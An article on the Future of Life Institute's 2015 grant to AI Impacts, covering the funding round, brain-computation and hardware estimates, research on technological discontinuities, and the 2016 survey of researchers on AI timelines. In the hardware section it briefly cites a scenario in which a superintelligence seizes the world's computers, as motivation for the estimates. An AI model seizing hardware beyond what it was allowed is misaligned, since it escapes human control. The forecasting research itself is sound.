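# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant to Katja Grace for AI Impacts

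## The grant and the project it paid for

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $49,310 for AI Impacts, a research project on when advanced AI will arrive and what effects it will have. The principal investigator was Katja Grace, who co-founded the project. Her institution was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that houses AI Impacts and works on keeping very capable AI systems in line with human interests. The grant ran from September 2015 to September 2016 and mainly paid for a part-time researcher. Elon Musk provided most of the money for the grant round. The project's best-known work, a survey of machine learning researchers, dates from the grant year. AI Impacts lists it as the 16th most discussed journal article of 2017.

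### AI Impacts before the grant

Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, started AI Impacts in 2014. They had been trying to rank philanthropic causes using structured arguments and rounds of discussion. According to AI Impacts, they turned to AI risk when they saw how little anyone had researched or written down the considerations, although many decisions, including their own, depended on them. They also replaced the structured arguments, which had proved fragile, with a looser collection of linked pages.

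In January 2015 the project got a better website. According to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015), a donor had given MIRI money for this, and MIRI worked with Grace and Christiano to move the old pages to a sturdier platform and improve some of them. Grace was then a part-time researcher at MIRI, and Christiano was a frequent collaborator. The project therefore had a host, a website and a body of articles well before any FLI money arrived.

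Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, rested the project on two premises. The first is that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter. Having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, and a transition that takes a week is very different from one that takes a decade. The second is that existing data and reasoning can improve people's guesses about those details. Researchers can track progress in the subfields of AI, estimate how much hardware would match a human brain, or measure how extra labor affects software. The project depends more on the second premise, because many people would accept that the timing of AI matters but still doubt that anyone can predict it.

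Grace responded to that doubt by breaking the large questions into smaller ones until she reached questions a person could look up. For example, whether AI will pass human level in a sudden spurt depends partly on whether AI software tends to improve in jumps. That leads to the question of when technologies in general improve in jumps, and then to why explosives did so with nuclear weapons, which can be studied in the historical record. Each question or body of evidence was to have its own page, which could be revised as new evidence and objections came in. Grace called the result "a (brief) encyclopedia" of forecasting research.

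AI Impacts says its intended readers are AI researchers, philanthropists who fund such research, and policymakers whose decisions may depend on what they expect from AI. Besides AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach stated levels of ability, the project covers the economic effects of human-level AI, the technical routes that might lead to it, the goals such systems might pursue, and whether anyone can say anything useful about the long-run effects of choices made today.

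On 21 May 2015 Grace (2015) opened a page for donations. She argued that AI is a very big deal, that forecasting is a neglected part of preparing for it, and that inexpensive projects could improve the forecasts. She hoped to quantify these claims later. Donations would pay for more of the same work, including "AI Impacts' existence", which suggests that the budget was thin. Full proposals for FLI's grant round had been due four days before the page opened.

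### The 2015 round

The grant round grew out of FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where 79 participants attended three days of talks on the future of AI. Musk then announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI issued a call for proposals on 22 January. The call, preserved as FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered about $6 million in a first wave. FLI expected to give small teams project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and to make larger grants for founding research centers.

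FLI's project grants were open to any project aimed at making AI more robust or beneficial, but AI Impacts was not an obvious fit. The sample topics, which FLI described as an incomplete list, were mostly in computer science, law and economics. FLI mentioned forecasts of AI development itself only under the policy centers.

Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, due on 1 March. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages, which outside experts then reviewed in confidence. A second panel met in late June to rank the proposals and adjust budgets. The standard was expected impact per dollar, and FLI encouraged tight budgeting. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, later reported that FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this might have helped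 drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions. The preference for small budgets must have helped AI Impacts, which wanted only one part-time salary.

FLI announced the results on 1 July, with 37 winners out of nearly 300 applicants. By then Open Philanthropy had joined the round as a second donor. It had read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisors, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its representatives attended the June panel, where they focused on the proposals whose funding depended on how much it gave, and it settled on $1,186,000. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August 2015.

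The field was small, and the people who gave, judged and applied for this money often knew one another. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the original version of Open Philanthropy's write-up, lists such ties. MIRI's former executive director had become a research analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Christiano won his own $50,000 grant in the same round for a different project. None of this shows that anyone favored AI Impacts.

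Published totals for the round differ. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7,186,000. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives this as "about $7 million", and its annual report, *Making a Difference*, gives it as $7.1 million. The $11 million in the announcement's title also includes the $4 million of Musk's donation that FLI was holding back for later work. FLI's current program page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, and the 37 amounts itemized in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. FLI paid its multi-year grants one year at a time and warned grantees that it might cut some or end them early, so the $6.5 million may reflect what it finally awarded, though this is a guess.

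AI Impacts received between 0.69 and 0.76 percent of the round, depending on which total is used. The mean award was about $181,000 on the itemized list, or $176,000 if the total was $6.5 million. A single $1.5 million grant for a research center led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford raises the mean; the median was $125,000. Only three of the 37 awards were smaller than Grace's. The gap is smaller per year. AI Impacts got $49,310 for one year, while many of the other grants ran for three years, at an average of around $60,000 a year according to Open Philanthropy, which was surprised that the figure was so low.

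### Whose money it was

Musk supplied about five-sixths of the money for the 2015 grants, which people often describe as his. Nobody outside the process can say whether this particular grant depended on his money or on Open Philanthropy's. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after a year and a half, it estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" for funding when it decided to contribute. It did not name them, to avoid harming their reputations. It also thought that FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other budgets.

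AI Impacts is a plausible candidate for Open Philanthropy's money because it was a one-year project. Musk gave his money on the condition that FLI spread it evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. A round that included one-year and two-year projects could hardly use up its whole budget on those terms, since such projects drew nothing in the later years. Open Philanthropy gave this as one of the problems its own contribution solved. But a one-year project could also draw on Musk's first $2 million, so the project's length doesn't show whose money funded it. In July 2015 MIRI credited Musk alone, but it is safer to credit both donors, as Grace did and as Kumar (2016) did in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, a profile that FLI published in a series on its grantees.

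### The terms

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023), the grant's entry in FLI's database, lists $49,310 as the "amount recommended". The amount is "recommended" because FLI advised on the grants and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid them from a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants on its adviser's recommendation. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) allows two months for checks on the grantees, with payment on 1 September 2015 and an end date of 31 August 2016 for one-year grants. Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals*, the money went to the investigator's institution, which passed it on and could charge at most 15 percent for overhead. For AI Impacts that would be no more than about $7,400.

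There is good evidence that FLI paid the full $49,310, but it is indirect and doesn't quite establish the sum. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, most of it on payments to the 37 teams. Malo, who wrote MIRI's review of the year, put MIRI's receipts from FLI in 2015 at $166,943. MIRI had won two grants in the round, $49,310 for AI Impacts and $250,000 over three years for its own research program. The whole of the smaller grant plus a third of the larger one comes to about $133,000. MIRI received about $34,000 more than that, so either the first instalment of the larger grant was more than a third or the total includes other FLI money. AI Impacts also names FLI among its past funders.

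*New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), posted on 4 July, gives the clearest account of what the money was for. Grace announced two grants. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford, had given $8,700 to support the project until September 2015, and FLI's $49,310 would fund it for another year. The combined $58,010 would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a small sum left for workshops and website upkeep. Grace did not name the researcher, who may have been Grace herself. Spread over twelve months, the FLI grant comes to about $4,100 a month before overhead.

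After the two grants, Grace wrote that AI Impacts no longer urgently needed support and that further donations would probably pay for contract work, guest research, short collaborations and data collection that she could hand to outsiders. Any work AI Impacts produced in the grant year could therefore combine a researcher's time paid for by FLI with outside help paid for by other donors.

Malo called AI Impacts Grace's "independent" project, although MIRI announced the grant as one of its own and collects donations earmarked for AI Impacts. FLI also seems to have considered the project independent, since its rules allowed only one full proposal from any closely associated group of applicants, yet both of MIRI's succeeded. Besides handling the money, MIRI used the AI Impacts site from 2015 to publish new research it supported on AI strategy and forecasting. The site gained 31 articles and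 27 blog posts in 2015, but FLI's money was available only for the last four months of that year.

### What Grace said she would do

FLI required every full proposal to include a summary for lay readers and an abstract for specialists, each at most 200 words, and it published both for the winners. In her summary, Grace wrote that many experts think AI will be able to do almost anything a human can do within a century. She wrote that this might mean humans lose control of what happens, and "very likely means they are no longer employable". Very little research, she said, had addressed when the change would come or how to make it go well. AI Impacts would look for studies that could help answer these questions, especially where they mattered to people making decisions, and would explain the results to a broad audience. The abstract added that the studies would be cost-effective and the articles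 would be in the public domain.

Grace named two pieces of work, both already under way. The first compared the brain with supercomputers. She had recently made a preliminary estimate of the brain's computing performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine moves through a network of connections. Measuring both on the same scale lets a forecaster use the trend in hardware to work out when a computer as powerful as a brain will exist. Grace added the proviso "given the right software", which is a large one because the calculation doesn't cover how long the software will take.

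The second was a collection of cases in which a technology had improved abruptly, meant to help judge how likely AI is to do the same. If large jumps are rare across many technologies, a forecaster needs a special reason to expect one in AI, and society can expect more warning. The argument depends on AI being comparable to those technologies, so someone who thinks AI differs in kind from explosives or superconductors will give the historical record less weight.

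Grace described her plans for the grant year only in the last sentence of the abstract. She would continue both projects, publish articles about several others in progress, and "start several new projects". She gave no titles, numbers or dates for these, although FLI had said in its call for proposals that strong proposals would state what the project aimed to produce and when.

Grace mentions no survey in either text. The phrase about new projects could cover one, but it could also cover almost anything else on the project's list of questions. The full proposal, part of which Grace linked to from her July announcement, could run to 15 pages, so we can't tell everything it contained from a 400-word published summary. In the published description, AI Impacts commits to the work on brains and sudden progress and leaves the rest of the year to Grace's judgment.

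## Research on computing power and sudden technological progress, 2015–2016

When FLI announced its awards in July 2015, AI Impacts had already published early results from both projects that Grace named in the grant's abstract. The best-documented work of the grant year consisted of other projects: interviews, a survey, estimates of the world's computing hardware, and the correction of an earlier paper on AI predictions.

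| Date | Output | Grant year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2015 | First posts on nuclear weapons and other abrupt progress | Before |
| 2 February 2015 | Page collecting cases of abrupt progress | Before |
| 6 May 2015 | Estimate of the brain's performance in TEPS | Before |
| 20–24 May 2015 | Analysis of MIRI's collection of AI predictions | Before |
| 6 August 2015 | Rewards for new examples of abrupt progress | Before |
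| 24 November 2015 | New researchers, interviews and survey plans | During |
| 16 February and 7 March 2016 | Estimate of the world's computing capacity | During |
| 17 May 2016 | Correction of a 2012 paper on AI predictions | During |
| 4 September 2016 | The world's hardware expressed as human brains | At the end |
| April 2020 | Final results on abrupt progress | After |

The September 2016 post appeared four days after FLI's standard end date for one-year grants, but it used figures that AI Impacts had published in February.

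In November 2015, Grace announced in *Recently at AI Impacts* that two former software engineers, Stephanie Zolayvar from Google and John Salvatier from Amazon, had joined to try out research. Zolayvar was making sense of recent interviews with AI researchers and checking supposed cases of sudden progress, and had written a glossary of AI risk terms. Salvatier was interviewing researchers with Grace and helping to design a new survey. Grace wanted the interviews partly to inform the survey, but mostly to get a full answer from one person rather than one-word answers from many people who might have misunderstood the question.

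Grace did not say who, if anyone, paid the newcomers, and FLI's money was meant for a single part-time salary. Salvatier was involved before the grant year began. Grace (2015) thanked him in August for "ongoing collaboration" in *Introducing research bounties*. The longer projects left less time for the website. AI Impacts' *Sitemap* lists only eight blog posts for 2016, at least two of them by people other than Grace.

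### The brain measured as a network

Earlier forecasters, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had estimated how much computing the brain does and used the result to predict when AI would arrive. Such estimates are usually given in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), which measures arithmetic. But a computer also has to move information between the parts that do the arithmetic, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) argues for measuring that movement too.

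As a computer grows, the connections needed to keep its processors in quick contact multiply faster than the processors do, so traffic between processors tends to slow the largest machines. The brain is also a very large network, and AI Impacts estimated that it uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals along axons, the fibers that link neurons. Evolution would presumably have reduced that energy use if it had brought little benefit. AI Impacts conceded that a machine designed differently might still face a different limit. Measuring signals between neurons was also practical because they are fairly easy to count, whereas nobody can say how many operations the brain performs without knowing in detail how it represents its computations.

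In the TEPS benchmark, a computer builds a large random graph (a set of points joined by links, or edges) and searches outward from a starting point, following the links. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't run this test. But if neurons are the points and synapses are the links, then each signal that crosses a synapse counts as one edge traversed:

Brain TEPS = number of synapses × average signals per synapse per second

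AI Impacts used figures of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 signals per second. Multiplying the low figures gives 18 trillion TEPS, and multiplying the high ones gives 640 trillion. Most of the spread comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20, while the synapse counts differ by less than a factor of two. The firing rate is a figure for neurons, and it holds for synapses only if neurons that fire often have about as many synapses as those that fire rarely.

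The best supercomputer on the benchmark in November 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached about 23.8 trillion TEPS. That is near the bottom of the brain's range and about one twenty-seventh of the top.

AI Impacts priced a billion TEPS at $0.26 an hour. Its estimates for the brain ranged from 18,000 billion to 640,000 billion TEPS, which would cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. To compete with a person paid $100 an hour, the price would have to fall by a factor of between 47 and 1,700. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS per dollar grows tenfold about every four years, though it was "fairly unsure" of this rate. At that rate, the price would fall far enough in seven to thirteen years from 2015, between 2022 and 2028.

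The estimate may be too low, because it leaves out communication inside neurons and because a signal in the brain could carry more information than a step in the benchmark. One author expected the difference in information to change the estimate by less than a factor of two. The brain's network is also much denser than the benchmark graphs, with several thousand connections per neuron compared with an average of 32 per point, but AI Impacts expected this to make little difference.

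Grace's proviso about having the right software matters more than any of these problems. By AI Impacts' figures, a machine in the brain's range already existed in 2014, but nobody knew how to make it do what a brain does. The calculation also doesn't set a firm minimum for the hardware, since a well-designed program might need less communication than a brain. In a later, fuller report on the brain's computing power, Coefficient Giving discussed the communication method only briefly and warned that none of the report's methods directly gives the minimum computation required.

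### How much hardware the world had

During the grant year, Grace studied the world's total stock of computers. One reason it matters is that, in a familiar scenario, a new superintelligence seizes most of the world's hardware to run itself, and the danger depends partly on how much hardware exists.

*Mysteries of global hardware* (Grace, 2016) started from an estimate of the world's total computing power that couldn't be right. The estimate, updated from one by Vipul Naik, was 3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPS. At about $3 per billion FLOPS, that much hardware would be worth roughly $100 trillion to $10,000 trillion, or 40 to 4,000 percent of the world's wealth.

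AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* estimates the world's computing power from hardware spending instead. The world spent very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015, which would buy 1 to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPS at the same price. If hardware lasts three years, the total stock is about three times that. AI Impacts lowered the bottom of the range to allow for growth in spending and for more expensive machines, then raised it again because a detailed inventory had found about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007. Its final estimate was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPS for the end of 2015.

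If the new estimate was right, the world's computing capacity had grown by at most 25 percent a year since 2007, after two decades in which general-purpose computing grew by 61 percent a year and specialized computing by 86 percent. Grace had no explanation for the slowdown. AI Impacts later added a notice that the page was out of date and might have been inaccurate even for 2015, so the apparent slowdown may result from an error in the estimate.

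In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) divided the world's total computing power by that of a brain. Published estimates for the brain run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, with a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, all the world's hardware would run 200 to 1,500 minds, about as many as a company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. The most generous combination of estimates gives 50 million minds, less than one percent of the world's population. With the largest estimate for the brain, the world's computers together could not run one mind.

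The estimate ranged from less than one mind to 50 million, which is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it did count against the idea that an AI that seized the hardware of 2016 would immediately have more minds than humanity. It also assumes that someone can turn hardware into general intelligence as efficiently as the brain does, and Grace admitted that nobody had any idea how to get that efficiency above zero. She published the estimate anyway, on the grounds that "I strongly favor sketchy projections over none".

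### Measuring a sudden jump

The other project in the abstract concerned discontinuities, meaning jumps in a technology's performance. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts kept revising until 2020, gives the example of a measure that stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and a jump of at least 100 years as large.

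Grace (2015) introduced the project in January 2015 using nuclear weapons as an example. Explosive power per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, so each doubling had taken at least 550 years. The first nuclear weapons then brought more than eleven doublings at once. At 550 years each, eleven doublings would have taken about 6,000 years, which is the figure Grace gave for the jump.

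The result depends heavily on measuring progress in doublings. In Grace's illustration, a weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. If progress had instead followed a straight line, at roughly two extra stumps every 1,100 years, the same jump would equal several million years of progress. The jump is enormous either way, but for smaller jumps the choice of curve can determine whether there was a discontinuity.

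The second case was high-temperature superconductivity. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance once it is cold enough, and from 1911 researchers slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures. Theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new class of ceramic superconductors. Grace first estimated the jump as equal to about 150 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts later divided it into a 26-year jump in 1986 and a 140-year jump in 1987, when one of the new materials took the record above 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterward rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

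These were still the only two large discontinuities on the list when the grant year began, according to *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) in *Discover*. To find more, AI Impacts (2015) had started offering $50 to $500 for each good example. Ten people had sent in entries by November, but Grace had not yet verified that any entry deserved a reward.

The inquiry ended in April 2020, after several more people had worked on it for years, with later funding. According to AI Impacts (2019), methods varied until researchers made them more consistent in 2019. The final collection covered 38 trends in 21 areas. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events.

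Many of these jumps came in trends so short or noisy that a departure of a century was not very surprising. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, therefore used the word "robust" for a jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend in her own judgment. Ten events met this standard with a jump of a century or more:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic
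- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- the 1987 superconductor

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the researchers later came across many where they weren't particularly looking.

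### From other technologies to AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps and described the result as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, so 32 percent is not an estimate of the chance of a discontinuity in AI. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent check on 50 technologies, found big discontinuities in 12. Its author guessed that a more thorough investigation would class a third of those as large and robust, which would leave four, or 8 percent. This rough guess suggests that the selection of trends could have made AI Impacts' figure several times higher.

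Across the 38 trends, the average chance of a large, robust jump was about 0.1 percent a year, but such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. The annual rate is low partly because some of the records cover long periods in which little happened. The 14 percent figure is more relevant to a forecaster who already expects AI to reach human level and wants to know whether the final progress to that level will come in one jump. Both figures are affected by the bias in how AI Impacts chose the trends.

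The choice of what to measure matters even more. Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 were in what AI Impacts called product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, which are desirable but aren't the main point of the product. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two discontinuities in total, neither of them large. Six trends are too few to be conclusive, but if the pattern holds, sudden leaps are more likely on a narrow AI test than in AI's overall usefulness.

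The size of the jump from nuclear weapons also depends on the measure used. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in power per kilogram at about 7,000 years, a little above Grace's first figure, but finds no clear gain in power per dollar. An early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, excluding development, while TNT cost around $10,500 a ton. This comparison favors TNT because its price leaves out the rest of the bomb. Cost per ton also misses much of what made nuclear weapons important, since a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

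Some of the ten events also had a cause that may apply to AI. Aircraft gradually got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. Once they could, they immediately beat the ships' speed by a factor of about four. An AI system that is useless until it can do a whole job might produce a similar jump, and people who tracked the underlying abilities could anticipate it.

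Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that the nuclear analogy people most often use for AI concerns the chain reaction, in which a pile of nuclear material goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The 6,000-year jump in the power of weapons is a separate matter, which AI Impacts later attributed to the gap between nuclear and chemical energy, so it is not evidence that an AI could improve itself in a runaway process.

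The 38 trends include very little direct evidence about AI. Only two came from the field, and neither had a jump of ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend was based on just two years of data.

In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. This is the finding that would matter most to someone preparing for AI, though Grace made it quickly and wanted someone to check it. If it holds for AI, a sudden jump would be a warning of faster progress to come, and planners should not expect a return to the old pace.

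### Who predicted what

In May 2015, Grace and Christiano also analyzed a collection of public predictions about human-level AI that MIRI had commissioned. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how they removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries and added some new ones, reducing the collection from 95 predictions to 65. For each prediction, they recorded the latest date at which the speaker thought human-level AI less likely than not and the earliest at which the speaker thought it more likely than not. A prediction of "about 2045", for example, counted as 2045 for both. The median dates were 2033 and 2037, respectively.

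Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who work directly on machines with broad human-like abilities, expected human-level AI much sooner than other AI researchers did, a difference the overall medians don't show. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for the others. There were only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others, and Christiano had sorted them quickly, mostly from his own knowledge of the field. Even so, about 85 percent of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did.

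In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) offered three explanations. AGI researchers may know more because they are closest to the work, which would be a reason to trust them. They may also underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. Or optimists may be more likely to enter the field, and Grace found it hard to imagine that this played no part. She compared the shapes of the groups' predictions, but all three explanations fitted about equally well, so she couldn't tell from the data whom to believe. A forecaster's choice of whom to count as an expert could therefore move the median by almost two decades.

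Public predictions were also biased toward early dates, because people with exciting views have more reason to announce them. Surveys of similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later. A speaker's age had almost no correlation (−0.017) with how far away they predicted AI to be, which counts against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it.

People in the small field of AI forecasting read these pages. In a 2016 report on AI timelines, Open Philanthropy relied heavily on the work of Grace and Christiano, who had published much of the best recent research.

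### The error in the 2012 paper

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had used MIRI's collection of predictions to conclude that experts' predictions contradicted one another and were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". In May 2016, Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the second finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The public data had a column labeled "expert authority", but it recorded how a person had reached the prediction, and no column recorded whether the person was an expert.

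That label covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. It did not cover experts who used a model or an argument. The mistake was visible in the counts, because 62 predictions carried the label and 33 did not, exactly the numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Both authors accepted the correction. Grace had probably noticed the problem while using the data for other work, so this result of the grant year came partly from the 2015 analysis.

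Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by group, in which the groups' predictions no longer looked alike, though the numbers of people were very small. Among AGI researchers, 54 percent of predictions put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8 percent for the AGI researchers.

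The correction doesn't show that experts predict AI well. Two groups can give different dates and both be wrong, and optimists' choice of career alone could explain the difference. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, wrote that there was still a case against expert forecasts because experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise is very hard to develop in a field like this one. Sotala is right, although the 2012 paper lost its most striking result. Grace had delayed her post, hoping to sort the people properly and repeat the comparison, but she ran out of time and published without it.

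## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Public predictions are biased toward early dates, and a survey can partly avoid this bias by questioning a whole professional group. AI Impacts was designing such a survey by November 2015, when Grace wrote that she wanted less ambiguous and more current answers than earlier surveys had.

### From interviews to publication

Grace and Salvatier developed the questions by interviewing machine learning researchers. On 30 March 2016, Grace (2016) asked readers of the project's blog for concrete tasks that AI couldn't do yet but might do before it surpassed humans at everything. She wanted some that were nearly within reach and some that were very hard, all close enough to existing projects that a researcher could picture the work. Her examples included assembling any LEGO set from its instructions. Readers suggested writing a bestselling novel,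 reading text aloud as well as a voice actor, and working out the laws of physics from sensor data. The final survey included very similar tasks.

Grace had meant to describe the project before surveying anyone, when criticism would be more useful, but she and her colleagues were too eager to start. Grace (2016) reported in *Metasurvey* that by 12 May they had some responses and about a thousand people still to ask. She gave blog readers a copy of the survey and invited them to guess the median answers, so they would know later whether the results should surprise them.

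Respondents completed the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Kumar's profile of Grace for FLI calls it a "2015 survey", but 2015 is the year of the conferences where its recipients had published papers.

AI Impacts' results page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), is dated June 2016 at the top, but the suggested citation at the bottom gives 14 December 2016. AI Impacts also uses the December date on its wiki copy and for a companion page, *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016). December is almost certainly right, since the survey was open until 28 June.

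Even in December the page probably didn't contain the main results. In June 2017, Grace apologized in *Some survey results!* (2017) for the delay in releasing them. She said she had feared spoiling their news value for academic publishers, and promised to add results to the page as she released them. The paper had gone online in May 2017, and the journal version, Grace's *Viewpoint* (2018), followed a year later.

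### The questions

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 of these researchers, and 352 (21 percent) responded. Each respondent answered a random subset of the questions, which took about 12 minutes, and Grace's team offered payment.

The central question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, a machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical person. A stricter definition should produce later dates,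 and the median answer to the most similar question in the 2016 survey was 2057, compared with medians between 2035 and 2050 in earlier surveys.

AI Impacts asked in two ways when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing (the fixed-probability version). The other half gave the chance that it would exist within set numbers of years (the fixed-year version). Either way, each respondent gave three points on a curve of the chance of HLMI over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 percent after 9 years and 50 percent after 45 years, in 2061.

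### Forty-five years or 122

Some respondents answered a different question, about the full automation of labor, the point at which someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their average curve reached a probability of 10 percent after 20 years and 50 percent after 122 years, in 2138.

Respondents put full automation 77 years after HLMI, but it should come no later than HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The plain medians differ in the same way, so the curve-fitting didn't cause the gap. Grace gives medians of 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation in the fixed-probability version. In the fixed-year version, the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for full automation.

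The most likely explanation is that earlier questions influenced the answers. Respondents given the HLMI question answered it without any lead-in questions. Those given the automation question first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named and dated an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The median for that occupation was 100 years. Someone who has just said that one job will take a century to automate can hardly say that all jobs will take 40 years, whereas respondents given the HLMI question weren't prompted to think of a particular hard case. This is an inference from the order of the questions, and the paper doesn't report a test of it.

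The headline estimate of 45 years depends on which question a reader treats as the main one. If AI Impacts had asked only about occupations, the headline would have been a date in the next century. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because the gap comes from the questions and not from who happened to reply. It is hard to say which question is better. Thinking about specific jobs may correct a careless answer, or it may make people focus too much on the job that is hardest to automate. The survey shows that many researchers took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within their lifetimes, but not that they had a settled view of the date.

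The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities had a smaller effect. The median respondent said 40 years when asked when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, but gave only a 30 percent chance when asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years. The comparison is exact only because AI Impacts asked about 40 years by mistake, having meant to ask about 50. People gave later dates in the fixed-year version for nearly everything. Psychologists had seen this effect before but couldn't say which version was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

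AI Impacts also tried an indirect method from the economist Robin Hanson. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. If 20 percent of the distance was covered in ten years, the rest would take another 40 at the same pace. Hanson had found that this method gives much later dates than asking directly. The method assumes steady progress, but 67 percent of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, which had a median length of only six years.

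### Who expected what

Individual forecasts varied widely, but the respondents don't seem to have known this. Grace noted that more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

Forecasts differed most clearly by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. The 50 percent date was 30 years away for those educated in Asia and 74 years away for those educated in North America. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years. In a regression that also controlled for gender, seniority, citations and the version of the question, a North American education was associated with a predicted wait nearly three times as long as an Asian one. Seniority and citations were barely related to the forecasts. The paper does not explain the regional gap, and many of the Asian-educated respondents were studying or working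 elsewhere by the time of the survey.

Respondents also judged what drives progress in AI, which is relevant to the hardware research AI Impacts was doing in the same months. The cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and the median respondent thought AI would have made 50 percent less progress if the cost had fallen by only a factor of five. The median estimate was also 50 percent less progress if algorithms had improved half as much, but only 30 percent less if researchers had put in half as much effort. Between 59 and 71 people answered each question. The answers suggest that forecasters should watch hardware and algorithms about equally closely.

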